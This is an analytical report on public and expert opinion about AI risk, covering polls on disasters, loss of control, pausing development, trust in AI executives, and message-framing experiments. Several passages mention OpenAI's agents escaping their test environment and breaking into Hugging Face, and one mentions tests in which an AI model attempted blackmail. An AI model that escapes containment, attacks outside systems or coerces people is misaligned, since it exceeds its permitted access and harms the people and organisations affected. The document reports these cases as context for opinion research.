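In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public some of the questions it put to its expert panel. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI disaster causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median member of the public gave 35%.

The low threshold is probably one reason. Fifty deaths is fewer than in many airliner crashes, and 2050 is a long way off. Specialists who work with AI can easily think of ways such a disaster could happen, for example through an error in a hospital network or a power grid. An expert who told Pew Research Center in 2024 that major harm was "not too likely" could have been thinking of something on the scale of a war, and could consistently have given this smaller disaster a 62% chance.

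Experts also expect much faster AI progress than the general public does, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which describes the panel's first results. Someone who expects AI to run factories and air traffic in 2050 has reason to expect both more benefits and more accidents than someone who expects slightly better chatbots. This would explain why experts gave higher answers than the public did, in 2024 about productivity and in 2026 about the chance of a disaster.

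The public sample may also explain some of the difference. It consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier research, with their answers reweighted to match the population. People who enjoy making forecasts may be less inclined to expect disaster than the typical adult. Opinion could also have changed between 2024 and 2026, but the public's general concern about AI was about the same in both years, so a change would have to be very uneven to reverse the order.

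The institute's account of this survey does not report the public's estimate for the much larger catastrophe, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies. The public and experts therefore cannot be compared on the outcome that most resembles the extinction questions in opinion polls. If people have trouble judging very small chances, the public's estimate could well be higher than the experts' for this catastrophe, even though it was lower for the smaller one.

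### Why experts expect more good and less harm

People who think a technology will do more harm than good rarely choose a career in it. This selection probably explains much of the experts' optimism in the 2024 survey, although nobody has measured it directly. Measuring it would require asking students about AI before they chose a field and again some years later. Selection can also make a group more worried, as it does among AI safety specialists, many of whom chose their work because they were worried.

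The sex ratio in the field explains a little of the gap between experts and the public. Among experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. If women had made up half of the expert sample, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still about three times the public's 17%. Female experts were also three times as likely to be positive as women in general (12%).

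Experts may be more positive about AI because their salaries depend on it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also suggest that experts may play down risks they could be causing themselves, though they consider it just as possible that voters overestimate vivid dangers such as terrorism. If money were the main reason, experts at companies should be much more positive than those at universities. In the 2024 survey, 63% of company experts and 55% of university experts expected a positive impact, a difference barely larger than chance could produce in samples of this size. University researchers also have a financial interest in AI, since their grants and their students' job prospects depend on it. But where they work can't by itself explain why academics are more than three times as likely as the public to expect a positive impact.

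Experts at companies had more confidence in their own industry. Among them, 39% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of experts at universities.

Those figures count against another common explanation, that the public worries more because it distrusts AI companies. Among adults, 59% had little or no confidence in the companies, almost the same share as among university experts, yet the two groups disagree about where AI is heading. Distrust of government differs a little more, at 62% of adults and 53% of all experts, but not by enough to explain gaps of 30 points or more. Distrust could still matter more to people who have no other way of judging AI. An engineer who distrusts a company can examine some of its products, while most people have to rely on what the company says.

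Voters' difficulty with small probabilities could explain part of the 2023 result. If unsure voters moved the slider towards the middle, their answers would exceed the experts' by the most for the least likely dangers. The gap in likelihood was wider for the existential dangers than for the list as a whole, which fits this explanation, but sincere fear of an AI takeover would produce the same pattern. The explanation also cannot account for the 2024 survey, which used words instead of numbers.

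### Do people who know or use AI more worry less?

Evidence from outside the field doesn't support the idea that knowing more about AI, as experts do, makes people less worried.

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, put the same questions to elected local officials in spring 2022 and spring 2023, with just over 500 answers each time. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT was released and AI began to appear in the news every day, so officials had presumably heard far more about AI by the second. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, while the share who expected it to be positive fell from 37% to 22%.

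However, 52% of these officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Those with more education were more optimistic about innovation and less worried about a war between great powers, but more worried about surveillance. The researchers' main findings concern effects like these, not whether AI might escape human control.

In YouGov's poll of December 2024, Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were more worried about human extinction than adults in general. This counts against the idea that the public is frightened simply because it is ignorant, though it doesn't show that knowledge causes worry, since people tend to overrate their own knowledge.

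How worried experts are may depend on what kind of knowledge they have. Among AI researchers, those who had thought most about the social effects of very advanced AI gave somewhat higher probabilities of disaster than those who had hardly considered them. Somebody can know how to train an AI system without having studied the arguments about whether people could keep control of a much more capable one. Experts' lower worry in the 2024 survey may therefore come more from knowing how useful the technology is in their own work than from knowing those arguments.

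Differences in use fit this explanation. In 2024, 98% of the experts but only a third of adults had ever used a chatbot. Among those who had, 61% of experts found chatbots very or extremely helpful, compared with 33% of the public. The experts probably had better uses for them, such as writing computer code. Finding a tool helpful gives people more reason to expect benefits from AI than to believe that somebody could stop a future system that did not follow instructions.

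Comparing age groups doesn't clearly show how using AI affects people's views of it, since young Americans have grown warier of AI while young Britons trust it more than older Britons do. Researchers could isolate the effect by giving a random half of a group of non-users free access to an AI system and some training, and asking the whole group the same questions about control before and after.

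## Is loss of control what people fear most about AI, and does it shape what they want done?

Most Americans worry that AI systems could act on their own to harm people, but when they compare AI's dangers, they usually rank something else first, such as misuse, hacking or job losses. Large majorities also want AI development to slow down. Published results don't show how much of this comes from fear of losing control, because slowing AI down would also address most of the other fears.

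### People misusing AI, or AI acting alone

In late September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were the greater concern for 52%, and AI agents for 33%. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity. In a poll of this size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about six points between two answers to the same question, so the 19-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

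A forced choice can exaggerate a small preference, but CBS News asked about each danger separately a week earlier and found the same order. More people worried that others would use AI models to do harm than that the models would act on their own.

Both polls took place two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when runaway agents were in the news. People still worried more about misuse than about loss of control, so they probably did in months with less such news too.

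The two answers are hard to separate. Someone who fears that a reckless company will release a system it can't switch off could reasonably blame either the company or the system.

### Longer lists of dangers

Pollsters who offer more than two dangers rarely include loss of control among them. In the poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, which Ipsos ran from 9 to 13 October 2026 with a probability sample of 2,545 adults, people said whether the growth of AI carries a high risk of various outcomes. The Pulse of NH gives the shares who said "high risk":

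- AI hacking secure computer systems, 73%;
- the elimination of many jobs, 65%;
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 62%;
- greater economic inequality, 54%;
- human extinction, 33%.

Extinction's last place on the list doesn't show that people worry least about losing control, because extinction is only the worst possible outcome of losing control. People were also rating how great a risk is, so a very bad but unlikely event should come near the bottom. The top item, "AI hacking secure computer systems", may include some fear of losing control. It describes what OpenAI's agents did in July without orders from anyone, but it fits a criminal using a chatbot equally well. The third item comes close to passive loss of control. No item plainly describes an AI system that people can't correct or stop.

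Chapman University asks Americans every year how afraid they are of a long list of things, most unrelated to AI. In its 2026 survey, AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Corrupt government officials came first, as they do nearly every year. Three more AI fears made the top 25: damage to the environment, the replacement of human workers and harm to personal relationships. None of these five fears is about AI escaping human control. Chapman interviewed people in spring, before the July break-in.

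The margin of error is 3.79 points, so the order of the fears ranked third to tenth is uncertain, according to Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear*. For example, 51.9% feared AI harming politics, and 51.8% feared loved ones becoming gravely ill.

AI may have entered the top ten in 2026 because Chapman asked about more frightening aspects of it, rather than because fear of it had grown. Popular Science says that Chapman first asked about AI in 2026, but Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 11 High to Low* (2025) already includes an item on AI replacing workers, in 17th place with just under 50%. That item stayed outside the top ten in 2026, and the two AI items that entered it were probably new.

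Other surveys put jobs, privacy or politics first. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports that in August 2025, 77% of 4,446 adults worried about AI stirring up political chaos and 71% about it putting too many people out of work permanently. The 67% who told Reuters/Ipsos that month that AI would have consequences beyond our control were probably answering the same poll, since the samples were about the same size. If so, a loosely worded fear about control was slightly less common than the fear for jobs and as common as the worry that people would abandon human relationships for AI companions.

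In an April 2026 Fox News poll on whether AI helps or hurts various parts of life, voters rated its effect on privacy worst. The AI company Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025. Coinlive reports that 64% "cited job loss as their top AI fear", 56% cognitive dependency and 52% misinformation. These shares add up to 172%, so respondents must have been able to name more than one fear, and Coinlive's word "top" is wrong.

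| Source and fieldwork | What people judged | Highest | Closest to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | Is the risk high? | Hacking 73%, jobs 65% | Losing the ability to decide without AI 62%, extinction 33% |
| Popular Science, spring 2026 | Are you afraid of it? | AI harming politics 51.9%, AI hurting the economy 49.7% | None reported |
| Fox News, April 2026 | Does AI hurt it? | Privacy 63%, job creation 56% | None reported |
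| Coinlive, late 2025 | Which fears do you have? | Job loss 64% | Cognitive dependency 56% |
| Newsmax, August 2025 | Does it concern you? | Political chaos 77%, permanent job loss 71% | Consequences beyond our control 67%, if from the same poll |

When pollsters include something like passive loss of control in a list of fears, it ranks high. The fear that people will lean on AI until they can't think or decide without it came second in Anthropic's survey and third in October's, well ahead of extinction in both. Most respondents were probably thinking of schoolchildren and office workers rather than a government that can no longer run without AI. Still, this evidence suggests that Americans are more afraid of gradually giving up control than of having it taken from them.

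### What people mention without a prompt

Every figure in the table comes from people who had just read or heard the danger described. Far fewer people bring up loss of control unprompted. When Pew asked an open-ended question about AI's risks, about one in ten adults mentioned people's ability to control it.

Somebody can be worried about control and still not count among that tenth. In a Los Angeles Times interview, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up the film "Terminator", in which robots kill everybody, and said he didn't know where AI was going to land. If an open-ended survey question sorted answers by main reason, his would be counted under jobs. If asked to rate his worry about human survival, he might well answer "somewhat concerned".

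Gallup has for decades asked an open-ended question about the country's most important problem. This is a harder test, because respondents have to think of AI ahead of prices, immigration and everything else on their minds. Chapman's survey covers the same range of subjects but can't replace such a question, because respondents only rated items on a list that Chapman wrote.

AI's low salience matters more to politicians than to anyone trying to measure worry, because voters can sincerely want AI kept under human control and still vote based on the cost of electricity.

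### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes extends beyond expert surveys. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quotes the editorial and asks why people shouldn't care about both. That is a fair question, but finding out whether people can care about both requires testing them.

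Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments that exposed participants to stories about AI as an existential risk. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, the stories made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about current harms. If people had a fixed amount of attention to divide between dangers, their concern about current harms should have fallen.

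Polls suggest the same. In the October ABC poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction (40% against 24%), and also of economic inequality (66% against 36%). If fear of extinction displaced worry about inequality, Democrats should have been less worried about inequality. But this is weaker evidence than an experiment, because Democrats and Republicans differ in many other ways.

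One objection to the experiments is that participants could rate one danger as very concerning without lowering their rating of another, whereas money and parliamentary time are limited. Participants who kept both ratings high might still have moved money from discrimination to runaway AI if they had been asked to divide 100 dollars between the two. Reading a story once also differs from seeing the subject on front pages for months.

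A second objection is that the critics were never mainly talking about individuals. The 2026 review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. The review concludes that the experiments weigh against a simple version of the distraction claim about individuals, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

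*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines that institutional version step by step. It asks whether talk of existential risk has made politicians focus on the future, and whether that focus could distract them from present harms. It finds the claim "largely unsupported". Attention to immediate problems hasn't fallen as talk of existential risk has grown, and in some cases it has grown too. This is reasonable evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a smaller one, since attention to present harms might have grown faster without talk of extinction.

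### Pausing, slowing and prohibiting

Four polls from autumn 2026 asked about the pace of AI development, and a fifth asked about building superintelligence at all.

| Poll | Choices | Answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | Pause AI development to reduce risks, or continue | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% | Blaze Media |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September | Would slowing down AI development be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13%, the rest unsure or no answer | The Straits Times |
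| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, slow down for the same purpose, keep the current pace, or speed up | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, current pace 14%, speed up 5% | El Balad |
| AP-NORC, autumn | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slowly? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% | Los Angeles Times |
| Bryson Gillette, end of September | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | Oppose 58% | Mousicos |

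The Politico answers come from Blaze Media, and the Reuters/Ipsos answers come from *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* in The Straits Times. The full set of Quinnipiac options comes from *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* on El Balad, an Egyptian news site.

The share of Americans who want AI development to stop for a while depends mostly on what other answers the pollster offers. In Politico's poll, respondents could choose only between a pause, carrying on and "don't know", and 48% chose the pause. They presumably included many people who wanted companies to slow down without stopping. Quinnipiac offered "slow down" as an answer, and 47% chose it, while 30% chose stopping. Without the "slow down" option, Quinnipiac's figure for stopping would have been between 30% and 77%, a range that includes Politico's 48%.

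In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them supported both policies, even though a pause would rule out slow development too. They were probably endorsing caution in general, so it would be a mistake to treat either figure as support for a precise policy.

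The results also depend on whether undecided respondents are counted. Without them, 61% in the Politico poll wanted a pause, 81% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll called a slowdown good, and 80% in the Quinnipiac poll wanted to stop or slow down. The last two figures are closer than one should expect, since Quinnipiac let people choose the current pace and Reuters/Ipsos had no such middle option.

The direction of opinion is still clear. In each of the four polls on pace, at most 35% were satisfied with the present speed or wanted a faster one. Voters held similar views in August 2023, when 72% of 1,001 wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute reported in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The institute campaigns for safety rules, but its result is similar to Quinnipiac's three years later. Events in the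 summer of 2026 therefore can't be the main reason Americans want AI to slow down.

A pause also means different things to different people. Quinnipiac's first option is to stop development until somebody can evaluate the safety of powerful systems. A respondent who thinks that will take six weeks and one who thinks it will take 30 years could both choose this option.

Mousicos reports the only one of these figures that comes close to showing support for a ban. But some of the 58% who oppose companies building superintelligent AI might accept a government project, and others might dislike the idea without wanting a law against it.

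People seem to like rules when they can choose them over a slower pace. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute had voters compare policies for advanced AI. Voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative, and a proposal to override state AI laws did worst. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, far more than chose either stopping or slowing down.

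### Is it fear of losing control that makes people want a slowdown?

Fear of catastrophe can't fully explain why people want AI paused or regulated. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted a pause, but only 37% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity or posed a significant risk of doing so. At least 11% of Americans therefore wanted a pause without seeing such a risk. In the October ABC poll, two-thirds said the federal government isn't doing enough to regulate AI, twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. At least half of those who want more regulation must have other reasons, or be thinking of some milder loss of control.

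People who fear AI also don't always want a pause. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, so at least 15% of all respondents saw such a risk but didn't choose the pause.

Differences between the parties suggest that politics also affects what people want done. Equal shares of Harris and Trump voters were almost certain that AI will destroy humanity, but 58% of Harris voters wanted a pause. Among Trump voters, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted development to continue. In the AP-NORC poll, the parties agreed on the importance of human control, but about three-quarters of Democrats and only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Trump opposes a slowdown, and some of his voters have probably adopted his position while keeping their worries.

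Fear for jobs is the most obvious rival explanation. In the CBS poll, people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about AI in general, and worry about jobs was especially common among those who wanted the government to restrict AI. Comparing people who worry about control with those who don't therefore also picks up differences in fear for jobs.

An invented example shows how misleading that can be. Of 1,000 adults, 600 fear for jobs, and 80% of them want a slowdown. Of the other 400, 40% want one. Suppose that worry about control makes no difference at all to anybody's view, but that 450 of the people who fear for jobs have it, compared with 100 of the rest. Then

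want a slowdown, among the 550 worried about control: (450 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.4) / 550 = 73%

want a slowdown, among the 450 not worried about control: (150 × 0.8 + 300 × 0.4) / 450 = 53%

In this example, worry about losing control has no effect on whether people want a slowdown, but a newspaper could still truthfully report that people with that worry are 20 points more likely to want one. To isolate the effect of the worry, researchers can compare people who feel the same about jobs, or use a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each worry while holding the others constant.

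None of the published accounts of these polls includes such an analysis. YouGov could do it easily, because the CBS poll already asked the same people about AI acting alone, about jobs and about what should happen to AI development. The result still wouldn't prove that worry about control makes people want a slowdown, since a person who dislikes AI may agree with every complaint about it and every proposal to restrain it.

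Pollsters could learn more by asking about policies that address only one fear. Slowing AI down helps both a truck driver who wants to keep his job and someone who fears a machine takeover, so support for it doesn't show which fear is behind it. The AI Policy Institute found that 86% of voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Since an off switch doesn't protect jobs, that support must reflect a wish for control, though not necessarily a fear of losing it.

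Some opposition to AI clearly has causes other than fear of losing control. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% opposed a new data centre in their area, up from 65% in March. 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* links the local resistance to rising power prices and job losses.

### China and lost benefits

Large majorities favor safety even when survey questions mention international competition. These questions bear on the main argument against slowing down, which is that China would overtake the United States. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the US to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which about eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks to the US, and two in ten preferred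 rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

These questions offer a rather easy choice, because few people will tell a pollster they oppose being careful or responsible. A careful approach also needn't be slow. A tougher choice would be between a one-year pause that lets China take the lead and no pause at all.

Quinnipiac did mention a drawback in its question about independent safety standards, by adding "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% still supported them. But 77% of the same people wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, so the supposed drawback was something most of them wanted.

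Americans do care about competing with China when pollsters ask about it directly. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% called it important. AP-NORC's figure was slightly under half, probably because it counts only people who answered "extremely" or "very" important. About 80% gave human control one of those ratings. CBS News found that most people think the US must develop AI faster than China, and that most also want development to slow down. Both are possible only if the US is far enough ahead to slow down or if China slows down too. Respondents may have assumed one of these conditions, or they may have answered each question without considering the other.

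The CBS poll also found that very few people want to stop AI completely, which seems at odds with the 30% in Quinnipiac's poll. The results probably differ because Quinnipiac's option applied only to powerful systems, and only until someone could evaluate their safety, while stopping AI "completely" sounds permanent and would include tools that read hospital scans.

To measure how much mentioning China changes opinion, a pollster would need a split-ballot experiment in which only one version of a question about a pause mentions China.

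Losing AI's benefits is a weaker argument against waiting than one might expect, at least in the United States, because most Americans don't think they would give up much. CBS News reports that most Americans think AI can lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, and gives this as one reason few want to stop it. But in the October ABC poll, only 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, 20% that it would make people more productive, and 13% that it would create many new jobs.

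## Do people believe the warnings, and does framing change that?

About half of Americans think AI executives believe their own warnings about human extinction, and about a quarter call the warnings marketing. Roughly three in four have little or no trust in the executives, yet a similar share are concerned about human survival. In experiments, reading about catastrophic risks made people somewhat more worried immediately afterward. The published studies don't report whether the effect lasted, and hardly any compare warnings from different speakers.

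### Sincerity, trust and belief

Politico asked about the warnings most directly, in a September 2026 poll. According to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, about half of the 2,064 adults thought AI executives sincerely believe their technology could eventually destroy humanity. Another 26% said executives talk this way to make their products seem more powerful or important. The remaining quarter or so presumably didn't know.

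Landymore's conclusion that "the public is buying what AI leaders are saying" goes further than the figures support. The question was about sincerity, and a sincere executive can be wrong or can notice that a warning helps sales. In the same poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, so at least roughly one adult in eight saw such a risk without calling the executives sincere.

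The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about trust in the leaders of AI companies in general, not about their warnings. Only 3% had a lot of trust in them and 21% had some, while 29% had not so much and 45% had none at all. Together, 74% had little or no trust, and 73% of the same respondents were concerned about human survival. The two groups must overlap by at least

73 + 74 − 100 = 47%

of all adults. So almost two-thirds of the people who are worried, and possibly all of them, distrust the leaders of the companies that build AI.

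Distrust can be a reason to accept the warning. A passenger who thinks an airline cuts corners has more reason to believe its director's warning that the planes might crash. Many Americans seem to see AI companies this way. The Straits Times reports that in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 73% worried that the companies haven't gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

People may also believe a distrusted speaker who seems to be speaking against their own interest, as when a tobacco executive admits that cigarettes kill. This only works if the warning really does hurt the speaker, which is exactly what those who call it marketing deny. And people can take the warning from somebody else, such as a university scientist or an employee who has resigned. That doesn't remove all suspicion. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he wrote that his post was not a marketing ploy, and some commentators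 still didn't believe him, according to the Polish news site Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?*

People who agree with the warnings may not believe them deeply. In The Argument's poll of early June 2026, 27% of voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but didn't list AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both. Some of the 25% may think the danger is far off or that voting can't prevent it. Others may have agreed with an alarming statement that they rarely think about or act on. Some British adults told Opinium that warnings had made them use AI less, which is better evidence of real belief, although nobody checked their reports.

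### Are the warnings marketing?

Executives have reasons to describe their products as dangerously powerful. The former technology executive Steve Dowling says in Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), "It's part fundraising, it's part justifying their existence". Dario Amodei has argued that the responsible course is to build the most powerful AI with strong safeguards before less careful competitors do. That argument is also a reason to invest in Anthropic, which raised $30 billion in February 2026.

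Rivals also dismiss AI companies' warnings as marketing. When Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos cybersecurity tool because criminals might misuse it, OpenAI's Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*. OpenAI soon released its own security tool, also with restricted access, so either it had adopted the same marketing tactic or both companies had a real reason for caution.

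If the warnings are meant to win over the public, they aren't working. Fast Company cites an NBC poll from March 2026 in which 57% said the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, and argues that executives' talk of doom is one cause of public hostility to AI. But the warnings could still have a commercial motive, because investors and governments may react differently from consumers. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, told Axios that some executives say they are genuinely concerned. More Americans believe the warnings are sincere than believe they are commercially motivated, but opinion polls can't establish which is true.

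### What reading about catastrophe does

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on message framing. The three experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants from the online platform Prolific, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group saw none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to match the New York Times.

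Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. This is equivalent to about one person in four moving up one point while everyone else stayed put. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.31 points, which is a smaller share of the scale, and the rise was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

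The question behind these ratings was ambiguous because it asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and somebody can think AI capable of a disaster without expecting one. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions on likelihood and impact. They report no follow-up, so the effect may have faded within a day. The experiments also don't show whether "extinction" alarms people more than "loss of human control", because they grouped such dangers together.

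A longer text can change people's views more. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans seven or eight pages of excerpts about catastrophic risks. One excerpt came from a report by the Center for AI Safety, another from a New York Times article on Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and a third from Anthropic's account of tests in which an AI model attempted blackmail. On five-point scales, readers' ratings of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. Both changes are unlikely to be due to chance.

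Agreement with statements about loss of control fell by 0.14 points after people had read about it, because Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after. People first judged mild claims, such as that humans may rely too heavily on AI for important decisions, and later judged stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI systems off. Hou and colleagues compared the group only with its own earlier answers and found the evidence inconclusive.

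A comparison with the study's other participants is more informative, since they answered the same two sets of statements. They had read neutral texts instead, and their agreement fell further:

| What people read | Number of people | Change in agreement that humans may lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts about catastrophic risks | 97 | −0.14 |
| Neutral texts about language models | 337 | −0.35 |
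| Neutral texts about recommendation systems | 381 | −0.72 |

The alarming excerpts therefore seem to have raised worry about control by about 0.2 points compared with neutral texts on language models, and by almost 0.6 compared with texts on software that recommends films and purchases. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that chance can't explain the larger gap and probably doesn't explain the smaller one. The texts on language models weren't entirely reassuring. One passage said that nobody fully understands how such models work, and one of the later statements made nearly the same claim. The comparison is approximate because the team dropped people who failed a reading test, and far fewer of them came from the group that read about catastrophes.

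The study's main purpose was to test whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions. Half of the neutral texts had phrases such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other half used drier wording. The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. This finding does not support critics who blame public fear on journalists' habit of writing that AI "thinks" or "wants", at least over a single session of about 40 minutes.

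### What people find worth acting on

A message can change what people believe without making them do anything. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a politician. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times on average.

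Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Even among people aged 18 to 24, who were relatively receptive, existential risk came only fourth out of six themes. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is partly because people tend to push away reminders of death, and partly because they have nothing in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover.

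Headlines about extinction affected the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which suggests that people don't simply block out the idea. More likely, people can accept the danger and still find their children's safety a better reason to write to a politician. The method also only ranks messages against one another, so a message's rank doesn't show how many people it would move.

Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written sentence could pull down a theme's average. This happened to mental health because of a line about an AI therapist who made the speaker "doubt what's even real anymore". Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, and they had argued for concrete messages on other grounds. That is a reason for an independent team to repeat the test, ideally with messages about an AI system that people can't switch off.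 The data also need updating, since they ran the test nine months before the Hugging Face break-in.

### Executives or an incident

The closest evidence on whether it matters who gives the warning comes from focus groups. For *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), Engagious played scripts to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used a dial to record their reactions as they listened. The late July 2026 script said people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

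In the second round, in mid-August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious describes the persuasive effect as sizable and says that dangers people had dismissed as conjecture now seemed real to them.

This suggests that an incident persuades more widely than a famous name, but the evidence is weak. Engagious gives no figures or number of participants, and it didn't assign people to the scripts at random. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the better-received claim that it is dehumanising. And swapping three executives for a break-in changes both who is vouching for the danger and the kind of evidence. To separate the two, a researcher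 would have to attribute the same account of the break-in to a scientist in one version, a company head in another and a politician in a third. The experiment would need several thousand participants to detect a small difference reliably.

In the second round, participants brought up "2001: A Space Odyssey", "Terminator" and episodes of "Star Trek". But the new script acknowledged that the danger sounds like Hollywood, which may have prompted these references. Engagious thinks the comparison gave people a familiar point of reference. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that killer robots and heroic rescues instead make a takeover seem like fantasy. Neither tested film imagery against a technical argument.

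In the first round of focus groups, people backed six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for an off switch without convincing anyone of the risk of extinction.

### The Harvard talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is one of the few studies to ask the same people for a probability before and after hearing the argument. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the argument in a talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

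Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. He then talked for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, for example that models trained on human writing may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Around 180 people came. The survey had 129 responses before the event and 113 after it, and 89 people could be matched across the two.

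The main question used AI Impacts' general wording on extinction or severe disempowerment, with the added assumption that AI companies go ahead largely unimpeded. Respondents chose from seven probability ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range before the talk to the 60–80% range after it. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The talk looks about three times as persuasive by the median as by the mean, because the median can only move from one wide range to the next. Most people (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 went up and 6 went down.

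People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| How much people had heard about the arguments | Number | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing. The simplest explanation is that newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time, while the others had already taken them into account. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have gained more from the counterarguments. The 20% who went down were only two people, so the difference may be due to chance.

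They also asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone whose mind had just changed might decide that they had known very little before, which would produce some of the same pattern. Asking beforehand would have avoided this problem.

The talk also made people more confident in their estimates. The share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%, and confidence rose most among those who had known only a little beforehand. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority was already high and rose only from 93% to 96%, but strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

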